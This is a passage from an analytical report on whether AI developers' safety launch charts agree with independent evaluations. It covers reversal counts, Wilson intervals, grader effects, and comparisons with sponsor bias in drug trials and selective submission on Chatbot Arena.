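Several outside results come close to the rule. Most agree with the launch charts.

| Charted comparison | Outside result | Why it doesn't count | Same order? |
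|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro: prompt injection | Dziemian and colleagues: Opus 4.5 ahead of both | Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design | Yes |
| The same | Zhao and colleagues: Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Successor models | Yes |
| The same | Wizwand: GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Later models, and Sonnet rather than Opus | No, but close to the margin of error |
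| R1 without filter and GPT-4o: unsafe answers | *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*: GPT-4o ahead | GPT-4o's figure comes from an earlier study, and its version is unconfirmed | Yes |
| R1 without filter and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o: unsafe answers | FlagEval: Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 ahead of a later R1 | Successor models | Yes |

These results are reassuring about the two developers involved. In particular, a contest that tested the charted versions supports Opus 4.5's lead. Under a looser rule that included this contest and the GPT-4o result, there would be no reversals in five decided pairs.

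Other outside tests cover some of the charted models but don't settle the order of any pair. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The Opus 5 chart included Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro as rivals, and the Astra chart included Fable 5. But the reported results don't include Opus 5 or Astra, and the launch charts measured other things. The leaderboard gives buyers some of the information about Grok that Anthropic and OpenAI left off their charts.

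### How little a small count proves

Suppose that outside tests had decided 12 pairs and reversed two of them. This example is an illustration, not a finding. The share reversed would be 17%, but its 95% Wilson interval would run from about 5% to 45%. The interval shows which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with the count. For a share p of n pairs, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

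where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Someone who saw only the 17% might conclude that launch charts are usually right. The interval would also allow for charts that get the order wrong nearly half the time.

The actual count, zero reversals in two pairs, gives an interval of 0% to 66% for the reversal rate. The looser count, zero in five, gives 0% to 43%. To bring the upper limit below 10%, independent testers would need to decide 35 pairs, nearly every pair in the table, and find no reversals.

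Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula is valid only for independent pairs, and all six Opus 5 pairs use the same score for Opus 5. If that score was too favourable, several of the six orders could be wrong. The pairs are also not a random sample of safety claims. Outsiders can most easily retest public models on question-and-answer tests, and both decided pairs come from such tests.

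### What could cause a reversal

The closest thing to a reversal was Claude Sonnet 4.5's lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3 Pro on AA-Omniscience. The count excludes this result because Google hadn't charted that measure. Including it would make the share of reversals one in three, with an interval from 6% to 79%. For a buyer who cares most about false answers, this result would matter more than the two pairs that were counted.

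The choice of grader can also reverse the order. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared three commercial systems with several small open models. With one common grader, the commercial systems had lower unsafe rates than every open model. With SORRY-Bench's own grader, a small Qwen model complied with 13.1% of harmful requests, while the commercial systems complied with 17.0% to 23.2%. The order among the commercial systems also changed with the grader and the benchmark.

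A model that does well on one safety test may do badly on another. *DeepSight* (2026) tested 14 models for severe risks and found that eight ranked first on at least one measure, but none did so on more than two. UK AISI's tests put Astra and Sol in the opposite order to OpenAI's tests, but the count excludes that reversal because OpenAI makes both models.

No reversal in the count comes from a changed model or endpoint, but one could. DeepSeek correctly reported R1's results with and without its filter, yet an outsider who downloaded the model and ran it without the filter could record four reversals of the filtered results. A mismatch can also occur when a developer charts a model without its safeguards and outsiders test it with them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) says that independent testers mostly reach models through the API, where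 the protections are in place. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers also often update their systems without giving outside assessors renewed access.

A failure to reproduce would be the most damaging reversal, because an outsider would have run the same test on the same models and got a different winner. No such failure is known for these safety charts, but research on reasoning models suggests how one might happen. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven papers that claimed to have improved models with reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. The replicators saw no improvement, because the papers had reported scores for the original models that were much too low. A developer that ran a rival's model badly would create the same kind of false lead.

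### Other comparisons of developer and independent scores

No known study compares the order of models on developers' safety charts with their order in independent tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It groups about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models by model and benchmark. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of these model-benchmark pairs.

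Scores that different organisations reported for the same measure differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). Scores can differ without changing the order of the models, so this doesn't mean that half of all rankings are wrong. For example, if an outside tester's harness lowered every model's score by six points, the order would stay the same. A much smaller difference could reverse two models that were nearly tied. The threshold also ignores chance variation, so some of the disagreements may be noise.

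Reuel and colleagues also show why such disagreements are hard to explain. They looked at 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, and checked for basic settings, such as the limit on response length. The developers' records contained none of these settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average.

Developers were the only source for 0.8% of safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% of agent benchmarks. But the collection draws heavily on public leaderboards and widely used testing software, and no outsider can report results for a test that exists only inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

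Two other studies cover both developers' and independent evaluations, but neither tests whether the order of the models holds. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) puts figures from system cards and independent tests for ten models on a common scale. It had to estimate 13 of the 70 values, and it gives little weight to the resulting ranking because the test methods differed. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) scores how much detail developers and outsiders report.

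Developers' own reports often lack outside evidence. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only eight included any third-party evaluation. In eight, the developers had rerun the rival models under one setup, while in 22 they had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere. Closed models can be harder to check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of Anthropic's main results depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or configurations that customers can't use. It adds that such practices are common among leading developers.

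### What drug trials suggest

Medicine has much better evidence on what happens when a company tests its product against a competitor's. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, 33 of them sponsored by drug companies. Two doctors read the 30 suitable abstracts, with drug names and doses hidden, and judged which drug came out ahead. The sponsor's drug did so in 27 (90%). Different trials of the same two drugs therefore reached opposite conclusions, depending on which company sponsored them.

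Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for possible causes, one of which was dosage. Some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone a day, although evidence from the mid-1990s indicated that 4 to 8 mg was best and that higher doses caused more side effects. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg and so excluded its most effective dose, 20 mg. These choices resemble a developer's choice of reasoning effort or harness for a rival model. The researchers suggested asking the competitor to recommend a dose for its own drug, and AI developers could similarly ask each other for settings.

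The review could not prove that these choices caused the results. It described most of the biases as subtle and found that many sponsored trials met high standards. A later study of the same class of drugs, *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, left out trials in which people knew who was receiving which drug, because such trials had tended to favour the sponsor.

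In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) measured the effect of sponsorship more directly by comparing trials of the same pairs of drugs under different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three other trials. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved, and was 73% more likely to be the best drug in its trial. The effect was not statistically significant for antipsychotics alone, which made up about a quarter of the data.

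Most of the effect came from selective publication. Companies' trials were more likely to be published when their own drug had done well, and including unpublished trials reduced the effect. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. An AI developer could similarly name its tests and the rival models before testing begins. Reuel and colleagues found no link to such a registration for any benchmark in their collection.

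Launch charts, like sponsored drug trials, usually favour the company that publishes them. In the table above, the developer's own model leads in 24 of the 30 pairs with a clear launch order (80%). This is weaker evidence of bias than in medicine, because a new model is usually compared with older ones and may well be better. Sponsors' drug trials exposed the problem by contradicting each other, since two rival drugs can't both be better than each other. No two developers in the table have charted the same pair of models on the same score, so a similar contradiction could not appear.

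AI tests also cost much less than drug trials. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, and a company would find it hard to run dozens and hide most of them. An AI developer can run many tests without leaving a public record. Outsiders can also repeat a test cheaply if the developer has published it and the model is still available.

### What a public leaderboard suggests

AI developers have reported results selectively on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that measures general quality. Its users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

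The researchers entered the same model twice to show how much chance alone can help a developer that picks its best score. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The identical entries were within each other's margin of error, so a difference of a few ranks can mean little. The paper is less clear about how much entering more versions helps. It gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

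Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competed on the leaderboard and had complained that its model appeared too rarely. They disclosed this conflict of interest.

An outside organisation ran the votes on Chatbot Arena, and developers gained an advantage by submitting several versions. A developer that makes its own safety chart can gain one by choosing which tests to publish. Suppose two models are equally safe, and each of five tests is equally likely to favour either one. The chance that at least one test favours the new model is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. If the developer published only that test, its model would appear safer. There is no direct evidence that any developer has chosen its safety tests this way.

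Evidence from capability tests suggests that developers seldom inflate scores that others can check. The research organisation Epoch AI reran GPQA, a test of scientific questions, on models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that most developers' own figures closely matched its results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant evidence that models did unusually well on the benchmarks their developers chose to report. Both studies concern benchmarks that outsiders can run, so a developer that inflated its score would risk being caught. OpenAI does not run that risk with its private workplace tasks.
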